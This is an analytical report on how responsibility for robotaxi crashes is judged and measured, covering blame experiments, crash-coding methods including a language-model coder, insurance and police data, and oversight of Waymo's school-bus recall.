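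Professionals may judge their own colleagues this way too. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station who would be most responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed on an ordinary trip. Twenty-one chose the crew on board, although the crew didn't have to touch the wheel or pedals, and eight chose the system or its manufacturer. The survey was small and did not describe the crash.

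Automation can still reduce the blame a driver gets, even when people blame the driver more than the software. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, readers held a driver about half a standard deviation less responsible for a crash when an AI assistant was active than when it was off.

One result does conflict with Awad's. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* reports that readers blamed the automation and its maker more than the human in a semi-automated car. Its experiments compared crashes that the automation caused with crashes that the human caused, so only one side had erred in each crash. Awad and colleagues found no reliable difference in blame for such crashes.

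### When the software drives alone

In most robotaxi crashes, the person who might share the blame is in another vehicle or on foot. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) studied a similar situation with 967 trial judges in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*. In one study, judges read about a taxi that hit a jaywalking pedestrian who was glancing at her phone. Glare from a mirrored building had fooled either the human driver's eyes or the car's sensors. The judges assigned the taxi 52% of the fault when software was driving and 43% when a person was.

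In these judges' states, people who are more than 50% at fault cannot recover damages. Under that rule, 67% of the judges who read about the self-driving taxi would have let the pedestrian recover something, compared with 51% of those who read about the human driver.

In the second study, the taxi company accepted full liability and the judges only had to set an award for pain and suffering. They gave an average of $330,000 when software had driven and $256,000 when a person had. The median was $100,000 in both versions, so the difference in averages came mostly from unusually high and low awards. More than a fifth of the judges declined to name a figure.

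Rachlinski and Wistrich call both results bias. That is fair for the second, since the injury was identical, but more debatable for the first, because a judge might reasonably expect a car's sensors to cope with glare better than human eyes.

People also judge a cautious machine a little more harshly than a cautious person. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2026) gave 171 British residents nine stories in which a car met a hazard or an obstruction, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a stopped tow truck. The car stayed in its lane and braked or waited, because going round would have meant crossing a solid double white line. Readers blamed software for this more than they blamed a professional driver, although the researchers had expected them to forgive software for obeying the rule.

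The published blame averages, 3.86 out of 10 for the software and 2.83 for the human, don't fit the experiment's other figures. The same readers' blame averaged 3.54 after bad outcomes and 1.52 after good ones, so the overall average should be near 2.5, lower than either published average. The other statistics imply a gap of about 0.6 points between the software and the human. Readers mostly blamed the other party, such as the pedestrian, more than the car.

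People also blame machines for crashes that someone else caused. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a driving simulator experiment in which another car was clearly responsible. Participants who had been driving blamed the other car, but those whose car had been driving itself blamed their own. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* suggests this happens because people imagine a human in control, assume that the human would have avoided the crash, and hold the company liable for the difference in outcome.

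Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found in two studies that participants considered how hard a situation was, but blamed automated cars more than human drivers regardless.

### Why the results differ

Readers of the shared-control stories compare two drivers of one car, one of whom had the job of watching the other. If people think software is generally the better driver, as Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest, they will fault a person who fails to use it properly. They will also blame the software more when it drives alone, because they expect more of it.

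*Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) tested a third arrangement, the one that best matches a robotaxi and the driver of the car behind it. Across three studies, 628 people read stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine acted independently. They blamed whichever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine.

This seems to contradict the judges, possibly because the norm violations in these stories were clear, while it is arguable whether anyone should be able to see through glare. When readers can't easily tell whether a driver did something wrong, they may rely on their opinion of that kind of driver. A lawful but unexpected stop is similarly unclear, so people's attitudes to robotaxis may influence their judgment of it more than they would if the car had run a red light.

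Who acted last seems to affect blame less than who did wrong. When both drivers erred in Awad's stories, acting second changed a driver's blame by at most seven points, and not always in the same direction. A driver who hits a robotaxi from behind has usually both acted last and followed too closely, and these experiments suggest that readers respond mainly to the tailgating.

How people assign blame also depends on what they are asked. Awad and colleagues combined ratings of blame and cause in their first three studies, and participants could give both drivers a high score. The judges had to divide 100% between two parties, so every point they took from the pedestrian went to the taxi. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles*, 396 people rated five parties. When a car was fully automated, they put a lot of blame on manufacturers and the government, and little on its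 user. Someone could also think a tailgater behaved worse than a robotaxi and still want the robotaxi company to pay more, since compensation depends partly on who can pay and on whether people think a company should answer for its product.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes most of the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The operator shields the company from that blame, much as a car's crumple zone buckles in a crash to protect the people inside from the full force.

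The usual example is the backup driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to identify the pedestrian or predict her path. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide and did not charge Uber. In BBC Science Focus' *Human drivers should not be responsible for accidents caused by autonomous vehicles*, a teacher describes presenting the case to students with hints about the limits of human attention, without mentioning that the driver was watching Netflix. About half still blamed the driver and not the company.

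The idea fits a driver outside the car less well. The Uber driver had taken a job supervising the software. Someone driving behind a Waymo hasn't agreed to supervise it and can't switch it off, so readers' reasons for blaming supervisors don't apply. That person also has full control of their own car. A driver who follows one second behind a robotaxi and hits it when it brakes deserves a good part of the blame, whereas Elish's operator is blamed for something they could barely influence. And the judges put more fault on the software than on a human driver when the other party was a careless pedestrian, which is the opposite of what the theory would predict if it covered outsiders.

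An outsider can still be blamed for the system's fault, but more because the law presumes the rear driver is at fault and the developer controls the data than because of how people think. The motorcyclists who ran into Zoox's cars would probably have looked like the only ones at fault if Zoox had not admitted the unnecessary braking. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" fits safety monitors and remote operators much better, since they work within the system and may have only seconds to correct it.

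### What this means for a developer's wording

In the last of their three studies, Meier and colleagues found that the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. A developer should therefore be able to protect its car from blame without defending it, by reporting accurate details about the other driver's speed, following distance or phone use. Waymo left the routing error out of its US 101 report, so readers see one clear mistake instead of two and will probably blame the SUV's driver more, and Waymo less, than a fuller account would justify.

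Stating that the car obeyed the law probably also reduces the blame it receives. Zhang and colleagues ran two other experiments in which the car crossed the centre line and, in some versions, hit something. After a collision, blame for the car averaged 3.9 out of 10 when crossing was legal and 5.5 when it was illegal. When crossing was legal, readers blamed software more than a human only in emergencies.

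Each of these stories also told readers what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Waymo did the same after the Santa Monica crash when it compared its car to an attentive human. A sentence like this gives readers a worse human driver to imagine than they might have pictured themselves. Zhang and colleagues always varied this sentence together with the outcome, so they did not measure its effect separately.

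Small details about the human can matter too. Rachlinski and Wistrich varied the taxi driver's name in some versions, and 60% of judges put at least half of the fault on "Bonnie", compared with 43% for "Brad".

Withholding crash details may be a poor strategy for developers. In an experiment with 2,647 people, readers blamed automated cars more than human drivers when the account left out details of the crash. Tesla may have harmed itself this way by withholding its mostly favourable robotaxi crash narratives.

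A serious gap in these predictions is that none of the experiments varied who wrote the account, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. Awad and colleagues made some of their stories look like newspaper articles, but did not compare them with the same text attributed to a company or the police. Readers have a reason to distrust a developer's report that they don't have with an invented story, and nobody has measured how much less they trust it. Researchers could measure this by showing people Waymo's US 101 narrative under the name of Waymo, the California Highway Patrol or a newspaper, with the routing error included for half of them.

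## Classifying crashes without the developer's verdict

A reader who doubts one crash narrative can compare it with the coded fields, a police account or a news story. Nobody can do this for hundreds of crashes, so a claim that a fleet was "rarely at fault" is only as reliable as the sorting rule and the people who applied it. Researchers, journalists and insurers have sorted robotaxi crashes without relying on the developer's judgment of who was to blame. They agree that robotaxis seldom run into other vehicles. Their findings show much less about how often a robotaxi helps cause a crash in which someone else hits it.

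### Experts who read every report

The most careful published attempt is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from IIHS, which car insurers fund. It started with 1,692 federal records of crashes involving Level 4 cars between July 2021 and December 2024. These records described 977 incidents, because companies file updates and two companies sometimes report the same crash. The paper then dropped crashes for the reasons mentioned earlier, such as a human driving, and two more whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

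They then coded each narrative for the type of crash, whether the automated car struck the other party and whether it was the main contributor. They also asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, together 22% of the crashes. They counted the maybes as police-reportable, which makes the automated cars look worse.

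One check supports their judgment of severity. The developers' reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes coded as not reportable, 42% of those coded as maybe reportable and 68% of those coded as reportable. The study has no similar check on who contributed to the crashes.

Driverless Waymos had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The comparison excludes freeways, and the human rate includes drunk and distracted drivers. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymos ran into the car ahead twice, which is 91% below the human rate. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, compared with about 22 expected at the human rate.

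That last figure is 40% below the human rate, but the confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so it includes no difference. Waymo's own injury figures through June 2026 suggested that people rear-end Waymos about as often as they do other cars. The two results are compatible, and part of the gap may come from definitions. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the coders treated a crash as unlikely to reach the police if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. Waymo's figures count every minor injury, and light rear-end crashes often cause complaints of pain.

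The study also recorded which vehicle struck the other and whether the automated car was the main contributor, two things that people often confuse. Across the 159 police-reportable crashes, the automated car struck the other vehicle in 22 and was the likely or possible main contributor in 23. These totals are close only by coincidence, and the counts differ by crash type. In angled crashes, the automated car struck in six of 19 but was a main contributor in only three, presumably because some drivers cut across its path. In front-to-rear crashes, it struck in three of 53 (6%) but was a main contributor in seven (13%).

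So in at least four of those front-to-rear crashes, the coders thought the automated car was, or might have been, mostly responsible even though it hadn't struck anyone. A statistic based on who struck whom would count all four as the other drivers' fault, and would miss more than half of the front-to-rear crashes that the coders attributed mainly to the automated car.

Seven out of 53 comes from a small sample, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 25%. The sample covers every company's cars, including those with safety drivers. The count of seven probably understates how often the cars contributed, because it includes only crashes where the car was the "main contributor." If a robotaxi brakes for a plastic bag and a tailgater hits it, most readers would name the tailgater as the main contributor.

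The coding rules also exclude some relevant crashes from the front-to-rear category. To match police data, the researchers put crashes involving cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists in categories of their own, whatever the type of collision. If a motorcyclist runs into the back of a braking robotaxi, the collision counts as a motorcycle crash. All the injuries in the crashes that NHTSA attributed partly to Zoox's and Cruise's hard braking involved vulnerable road users, so the front-to-rear count leaves out the people whom needless braking hurts most. Among the five motorcycle crashes that IIHS judged police-reportable, the coders found none in which the automated car was even possibly the main contributor.

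The researchers accepted a code when two of the three of them agreed, and settled the rest by discussion. Two out of three people always agree on a yes-or-no question, so meeting this rule doesn't show that the coding was reliable. When the options were yes, maybe and no, they would fail to reach a majority only if all three gave different answers. The study doesn't report how often the third coder disagreed, which matters most for the handful of cases where the automated car may have been mainly responsible.

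NHTSA's own staff coded 1,493 crashes through June 2025 in a similar exercise, presented in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026). In 446 rear-end crashes involving light vehicles, the automated car was the struck vehicle 97% of the time. It struck the other vehicle in 12, and in six of those the safety driver had deliberately switched the system off.

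The staff also coded why the automated car had stopped or slowed: a red light, a stop sign, a traffic jam, yielding, or slowing for another vehicle or a pedestrian. This is the most useful field in these studies for judging defensive driving. But the list has no entry for a car that braked for something that wasn't there, or one that stopped because it had reached its limits, so those crashes presumably went under "other".

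### A language model as the coder

Teoh and colleagues called their method unsustainable because the number of narratives grows with the fleets. A language model can read thousands of narratives, and Jang used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026 into the crash types that federal researchers use for police reports.

The model's severity ratings were fairly close to those of the human experts. It classified 26.8% of the crashes in IIHS's sample as police-reportable or possibly so, against IIHS's 21.6%. It did much worse at identifying which vehicle struck the other. The form's fields for where each vehicle was touched showed 26 crashes in which the automated car was the striking vehicle, and the model classified only seven of them the same way. Relying on the model would have cut the share of crashes in which the automated car struck from 10.7% to 4.1%.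 If the automated car was the struck vehicle in all the others, it would appear to have struck once for every 23 times it was struck, instead of once for every eight.

Overall accuracy hid this failure. The model got the striking role right in 87% of the crashes that Jang could score, but if the automated car is the struck vehicle nine times in ten, a coder who always wrote "struck" would score 90%.

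Jang concludes that the model adopted the framing of the companies that wrote the narratives, even though its instructions were to go by contact geometry and never by fault. The instructions may have contributed, because they defined a struck car as one that was "stationary or lawfully-proceeding" when hit. Whether a car was proceeding lawfully is a legal question, and the answer usually comes from the developer's narrative. The contact fields can be wrong too. They record where the vehicles touched, and the marks are much the same whether a car reverses into a robotaxi's front bumper or the robotaxi runs into the car. The model could therefore have been right in some of the 19 disagreements.

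Each request to the model also included the name of the reporting company. In a separate test, Jang changed details that should not matter and checked whether the model's verdict on police-reportability changed. Renaming the company changed the verdict in 14% of cases. Some of these changes may be noise, since a model can label the same text differently on two runs, but the result is a good reason to remove company names before anyone codes the reports.

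Narratives also omit some facts recorded in the coded fields, and neither a person nor a model can recover those facts from the text alone. Of 241 crashes with an injury recorded in the coded fields, 18 had narratives that did not mention it, so the model marked them as not reportable. The same happened with 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag opened and 237 of 512 in which the fields named a police agency.

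*CrashAgent* (2025) used federal case files on ordinary crashes, a better source because the parties involved did not write them. A language model identified the driver likely to be at fault, and the system then changed that driver's behaviour in a simulator until the crash no longer happened. This tests the model's account of events, but it shows only that the driver could have avoided the crash, which is weaker than showing fault. In the earlier example of a human 15 metres behind a hard-braking robotaxi, either party could have prevented the collision, so the test would succeed whichever one the model picked.

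### Comparing crashes without mileage

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail to calculate a crash rate. Jang avoided the need for mileage data by using quasi-induced exposure, which estimates how much a vehicle drives from how often it is the innocent party in a crash.

Suppose a fleet drives m miles, runs into the car ahead r times per mile and takes a hit from behind h times per mile. Its strikes divided by its hits taken is

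mr / mh = r / h

and the mileage cancels out. For human drivers as a whole the ratio is 1. If other drivers hit robotaxis as often per mile as they hit everyone else, then a robotaxi fleet's ratio shows directly how often it runs into others compared with human drivers.

Researchers use this method widely. *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (Anowar, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2026) lists several studies that relied on it. One covered 98 million vehicles and found that those with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often.

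Jang calculated the 0.121 ratio from the contact fields, not the model's codes. The ratio ranged from 0.077 to 0.150, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash.

The method's weak point is that abrupt braking may lead other drivers to hit robotaxis more often. If they hit robotaxis k times as often as they hit human-driven cars, the fleet's true striking rate relative to humans is the ratio multiplied by k. At k = 1.5, 0.121 becomes 0.18, and at k = 2 it becomes 0.24. Robotaxis would run into others as often as people do only if k were above 8, so no plausible amount of bias would overturn the conclusion that they rarely hit the car ahead. But the method can't show whether robotaxis are rear-ended more often than human-driven cars, because it assumes that they aren't.

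Waymo's mileage makes it possible to test that assumption. In IIHS's data, Waymos struck others twice and were struck 13 times, a ratio of 0.15, but their striking rate per mile was only 0.09 of the human rate. The ratio was higher because people hit Waymos less often than they hit other cars, so k was about 0.6 and the method made Waymo look slightly worse than it should have. With counts this small, k could easily be 1.

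The NHTSA staff's count includes every minor crash that companies reported before the June 2025 rule change. In it, driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead six times and were struck from behind 256 times, a ratio of 0.023, or about a fifth of Jang's. The software may be especially good at avoiding light collisions. Drivers may also lightly bump robotaxis more often than they bump each other, which would violate the method's assumption for the kind of crash that a sudden stop at low speed would cause.

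### Journalists' counts

Reporters at Understanding AI found that 48 of 78 serious Waymo crashes were rear-end collisions. They judged that fault was mixed or unclear in four crashes, and that the most common mistake Waymo might have made was being too cautious. Unlike the academics who classified crashes, the reporters could use news coverage and interviews.

Their categories are less consistent than they appear from the totals. They sorted most crashes by geometry first and discussed fault mainly for the rest. The crash in which a Waymo braked for a dog in Phoenix is among the four mixed cases. The two crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo after what may have been phantom braking are among the 48, although the argument for blaming Waymo is stronger there. Adding those two, the US 101 crash and a crash in which the Waymo had stopped in a no-stopping zone raises the number of doubtful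 cases from four to eight, about 10% of the total.

The newsletter Understanding AI had done the same exercise for the six months to mid-August 2025 in *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*. Its reporter reviewed 45 serious crashes and set aside four that involved no driving mistake, such as one in which a wheel came off. The reporter judged 37 of the other 41 to be mostly or completely the fault of other drivers. In three of the remaining four, another vehicle sideswiped a stopped Waymo, and two of those Waymos had stopped to let a truck through on a narrow street. In the fourth, in Phoenix, a Waymo braked for a cat and several cars ran into it and each other.

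The later article groups two sideswipes of stopped Waymos on narrow streets with other crashes in which a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo, rather than with the mixed cases. The earlier article counted similar crashes as doubtful, so the difference between the two totals is not a reliable measure of whether Waymo improved. Only one reporter read the narratives for each article, so the articles don't show how often a second reader would have disagreed.

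These counts are still useful because the reporters describe each doubtful crash, so readers who disagree with a classification can change it. They couldn't do that with only a percentage.

### What a paid insurance claim shows

Liability insurance pays for harm the policyholder caused to others, so a paid claim is a judgment about responsibility by someone outside the company's safety team. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) compared claims against Waymo with a human baseline from Swiss Re, which insures insurers. The baseline drew on more than 600,000 claims over 125 billion miles and was adjusted to the postal areas of San Francisco and Phoenix where Waymo operated.

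Waymo had no bodily injury claims in 3.9 million driverless miles, compared with about four expected at the human rate. It had three property damage claims, compared with an expected 12 or 13. A larger follow-up covering 25.3 million miles in four cities found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

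An insurance adjuster assigns each party a percentage of responsibility, which Di Lillo and colleagues distinguish from legal fault. They counted a claim if it ended, or seemed likely to end, in a payment, and took payment to mean that the policyholder was partly or fully responsible. A Waymo that was 10% responsible therefore counts the same as one that was 100% responsible. An insurer may also pay a small claim because disputing it would cost more, or refuse a good one because the claimant can't prove it.

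When a robotaxi brakes unexpectedly and is hit from behind, the law presumes the driver behind is at fault, so many such drivers won't bother to claim. A robotaxi could therefore brake needlessly in front of hundreds of cars with almost no effect on its liability record.

State law on shared fault also affects the number of claims. In California or Arizona, a following driver who was 70% at fault could still recover something, so the crash would count as a claim. In Texas, that driver could recover nothing, and the crash would not be counted. The original study used only San Francisco and Phoenix, but the follow-up included Austin. The comparison remains fair because the same law applies to a local human baseline, but a claim rate doesn't measure the same thing in every state.

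One advantage of claims over most crash data is that they can include crashes in which the insured car touched nothing. If the people in the US 101 pickup won money from Waymo, the crash would appear in Waymo's claims, although Waymo's safety figures leave it out.

Three of the study's six authors worked at Swiss Re and three at Waymo, and the paper names no outside funder. Swiss Re loses money if it misjudges risk, so it has a reason to be accurate, but it also has an interest in a new line of insurance. Neither company publishes the individual insurance claims, so outsiders can't check them.

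Waymo (2024) drew a stronger conclusion from the follow-up, calling it evidence that the company had "no responsibility in the vast majority" of its collisions. The study measured claims per mile, but estimating the share of collisions with no responsibility would require claims per collision. Even then, a collision might have no claim because the other driver gave up on pursuing one. Waymo may well be right, but a low claim rate doesn't establish it.

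### What police reports record

Police officers have no stake in a company's statistics, and researchers have long used their reports to decide who caused a crash. *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (2016) gives the usual definition, under which a driver is responsible if they committed a driving fault that triggered the crash, such as leaving the lane or ignoring a sign. Responsibility in this sense overlaps with legal fault but isn't identical to it.

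The definition suits crashes with an obvious violation. It works less well when a robotaxi stops in its own lane for no reason, because the robotaxi has not ignored a sign or left its lane, while the driver who hits it was plainly too close. Officers usually arrive after the crash, and if the robotaxi was empty, they hear one side from a person and the other, if at all, from a company. Police also never learn of about half of all crashes. Even among the automated-car crashes that IIHS was confident a reasonable person would report, about a third showed no sign of police involvement.

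The crashes that do reach the police are the more serious ones, and this can distort the shares of blame. Suppose a cautious fleet has 100 crashes and causes 20 of them. Because its cars drive slowly, only two of those 20 are severe, compared with 16 of the 80 caused by other drivers. The fleet caused 20% of all its crashes but only 11% of the severe ones, so counting only severe crashes lowers its share of the blame. *Magnitude of selection bias in road safety epidemiology, a primer* (2018) gives numerical examples in which this kind of bias reaches a factor of five. The same problem affects IIHS's and Understanding AI's counts, because both include only the more serious crashes.

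### Comparing the methods

| Method | Who wrote the account it relies on | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert coding (Teoh and colleagues) | Developers | Automated car struck in 6% of front-to-rear crashes, main contributor in 13% | No figure for agreement between coders |
| Language model (Jang) | Developers | Model found 7 of 26 crashes in which the automated car struck | Adopts the developer's framing |
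| Contact fields and quasi-induced exposure (Jang) | Developers, as coded entries | Driverless cars strike about 0.12 times for each hit taken | Assumes that braking doesn't attract crashes |
| Journalists' reading (Understanding AI) | Mostly developers | 48 of 78 serious crashes were hits from behind, 4 were mixed or unclear | One reader, shifting categories |
| Insurance claims (Di Lillo and colleagues) | Claimants, adjusters and the developer | No injury claims in 3.9 million miles, about 4 expected | Misses crashes nobody claims for, and outsiders can't check it |
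| Police coding | Officers and the people at the scene | Depends on the study | Misses minor crashes and lawful but unexpected stops |

The first four rows all depend on what developers wrote, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than it looks. If a developer leaves out the reason its car stopped, IIHS's researchers, Jang's model and the reporters will all tend to blame the other driver because of the same omission. Jang's ratio is less vulnerable to this than the rest because a diagram of where the vehicles touched is harder to slant than a paragraph. Claims and police reports have different gaps, so a finding that appears both in them and in the narratives deserves more confidence.

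### A procedure for sorting a batch of crashes

Someone with a few hundred crash reports can avoid most of these problems. The first step is to make one record for each crash. Reports from before and after June 2025 belong in separate groups, because the struck-vehicle filter changed which light crashes companies report. Crashes in which nothing touched the automated car should stay in the data as their own group.

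Next, the coder should use the coded fields to record the crash geometry before anyone reads a narrative. The coder uses the contact areas and each vehicle's speed and movement to determine whether the automated car struck, was struck or touched nothing. This entry must not be treated as a verdict on fault. The simulator rule that Distelzweig and colleagues describe makes this mistake by clearing any car that was stationary when the crash happened.

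A separate field records why the automated car slowed or stopped. The NHTSA staff's categories are a good start, but the list also needs entries for a probable false detection, a car that had reached its limits, stopping to collect or drop off a passenger, and "not stated". If one company's reports are coded "not stated" far more often than another's, its narratives leave out more about why its cars slowed or stopped.

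"Contributed" and "at fault" need separate columns. Almost every party to a crash contributed to it in some sense, so the coder should ask whether the crash would have happened if the automated car had behaved as an ordinary careful driver would in that place. The coder should judge fault separately for each party, with "both" and "can't tell" as possible answers. Separate columns record the common case in which the human was at fault and the automated car contributed. A single fault column would leave out the car's contribution. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 analysis of 12 early accidents, put the automated car at fault in only one, but in most of the others the underlying cause was that the other driver had expected the car to behave differently.

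Four of the Waymo crashes described earlier show how the columns differ.

| Crash | Geometry | Why the Waymo stopped or slowed | Did it contribute? | Who was at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Mateo, traffic lights out | Struck from behind | Junction | No | Probably the driver behind |
| Phoenix, dog in the road | Struck from behind | Real hazard | Can't tell without the braking rate | Can't tell |
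| "Potential nearby emergency vehicle" | Struck from behind | Possible false detection | Yes, if there was no such vehicle | Probably the driver behind, perhaps both |
| US 101 | No contact | Not stated in the narrative; reached its limits, according to news coverage | Yes | Probably both |

Before coding begins, someone who won't be coding should remove anything that identifies the company, such as its name, a car model or the name of the software. They should also remove sentences that argue a case, such as a comparison with an attentive human driver. The coders can see these sentences after recording their first answers.

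At least two people should code every crash independently, and the results should include how often they agreed on each column. Raw agreement flatters a rare label. If two coders each mark 14% of crashes as "contributed" purely at random, they will agree 76% of the time (0.14² + 0.86²). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

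Coders who agree on 90% of such crashes have a kappa of about 0.58, which is moderate agreement once chance is accounted for. A language model can serve as an extra coder if people check its work on the rare cases, particularly those in which the automated car was the striking vehicle.

Finally, the analyst should publish the results under several reasonable definitions, because a developer that publishes only one result can choose the one it prefers. Jang found that among crashes severe enough to compare with police data, backing crashes seemed to make up about 10 times as large a share for driverless cars as for humans. But this counted any crash after which a vehicle was towed, and companies often tow a robotaxi that can't resume driving by itself, even if it has little damage. When the analysis counted a tow only if it was the other vehicle's, no backing crashes remained, and same-direction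 sideswipes fell from 2.2 times the human share to about a third of it.

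## Who can check the developer's account

An analyst who follows that sorting procedure still relies on what developers wrote. Only someone with access to the logs can find what they left out, and few bodies have the power to demand that access.

| Body | What it can demand | What the public sees | Does it assign fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA defect investigators | Reports and answers to specific questions from anyone | Short summaries without business secrets | No, it looks for safety defects |
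| NTSB | Evidence and testimony, by subpoena if necessary | Detailed reports with a probable cause | No |
| Civil courts | Data, documents and testimony relevant to a claim | The trial record, but little if the case settles | Yes, in percentages |
| State regulators | Whatever the permit or state law requires | Varies by state | No, they decide whether a company may operate |
| Insurers | Cooperation from their own customers | Almost nothing | Yes, to decide who pays |
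| British inspectors (planned) | Evidence and access to premises | Published reports | No |

Only courts and insurers divide fault between the parties to a crash, and most of what they learn stays private. NHTSA and the NTSB publish more, but they don't assign fault in their reports.

### How far each body can look

Federal law lets NHTSA order anyone to file reports or answer specific questions. The agency issued the reporting order under this power and can use it again to ask for details the crash form leaves out, such as mileage. It learned of the fourth Zoox collision this way, which the order had not captured.

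A developer's own report can prompt an investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) cites a report under the order as the reason for opening the Santa Monica investigation. Self-reporting therefore works at least some of the time, though the agency would probably have learned about a child hit near a school anyway.

NHTSA can't pass on what companies have properly marked as business secrets, even to state governments, so a state that wants the same data has to collect it itself. A state may have more leverage than NHTSA, because companies need the state's permission to operate. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of one of its cars dragging a pedestrian, while the federal settlement took almost a year.

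The NTSB investigates far fewer crashes, but in much more depth. It determines a probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't fine a company or order a recall. It invites organisations with relevant knowledge, including the developer, to take part as "parties". The developer helps establish the facts, but the Board writes the account. Federal law bars people from using the Board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can use its investigators' factual findings.

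A court can force a company to hand over more than most regulators ask for, but only if someone sues. The Benavides plaintiffs needed a hacker to find the data from the crash, and people are unlikely to hire one after a minor collision.

A developer's insurer can usually insist on seeing the data because the policy requires its customer to cooperate, but the insurer of the driver behind has no contract with the developer. Insurers may be in a better position in Britain, where the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the government to make self-driving companies share information with private businesses, including insurers, as long as the rules specify the purpose.

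### The school-bus recall

Waymo's recall over school buses is a good test of how much outside checks can add. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus showing its red lights, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymos repeatedly failed to do so. In Atlanta, according to NHTSA, a Waymo came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near students getting off, and then drove past the stop arm on the bus's other side.

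NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The crash-reporting order didn't help because there had been no collision.

Waymo explained the cause in December in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). According to the report, the company had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on to clear its path.

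Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related traffic citations, the last dated 14 November, and no collisions. The company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The Austin school district could check Waymo's filing, which gave the impression that the problem was over, because the district's buses have cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm. Axios reported that the district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said it had updated the software. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo dated 24 November, Topka (2025) cited 19 incidents that the district had documented and asked whether Waymo had made a suitable fix.

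The best-documented case came two months after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes the incident, which happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a query to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car went by, and the assistant answered "No". The Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind followed it.

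This failure differed from the one Waymo described in its recall. The car had stopped, but it set off again because a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo could truthfully report that it had completed the software fix even though its service as a whole was still passing school buses. Waymo's comparison with human drivers may be true, but it looks less reassuring here because five human drivers passed the same bus, and doing better than them would have been easy.

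On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency is investigating whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, and has not concluded that the fix failed.

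Even if most of the incidents came after the fix, it may still have reduced how often they happened, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete. Almost a year then passed before NHTSA opened its query, including roughly nine months of school. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after it, the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to about three.

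Outsiders can't replace these invented numbers with real ones, because NHTSA's public summary withholds the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a news site's reading of the filing. Bot Mutiny also quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March". That is encouraging, but a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of incidents, because a citation requires somebody to record the violation and issue a ticket.

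### Why NHTSA won't require verification

When NHTSA asked for comments on the reporting order in 2026, some commenters wanted an independent check on what companies file. Their proposals included third parties who would verify reports in real time, and cryptographic ledgers that would make it hard to alter a record unnoticed. Others, including state transport departments, were concerned about public access to the reports and about whether anyone could verify that they were accurate and complete.

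NHTSA refused in May, saying that design requirements of this kind don't belong in a rule about reporting incidents. Verification would delay reports that the agency wants while evidence is fresh, and it would add to the companies' work. NHTSA also investigates some incidents itself and compares the filings with police reports, news stories and complaints, so it doesn't depend on the reports alone.

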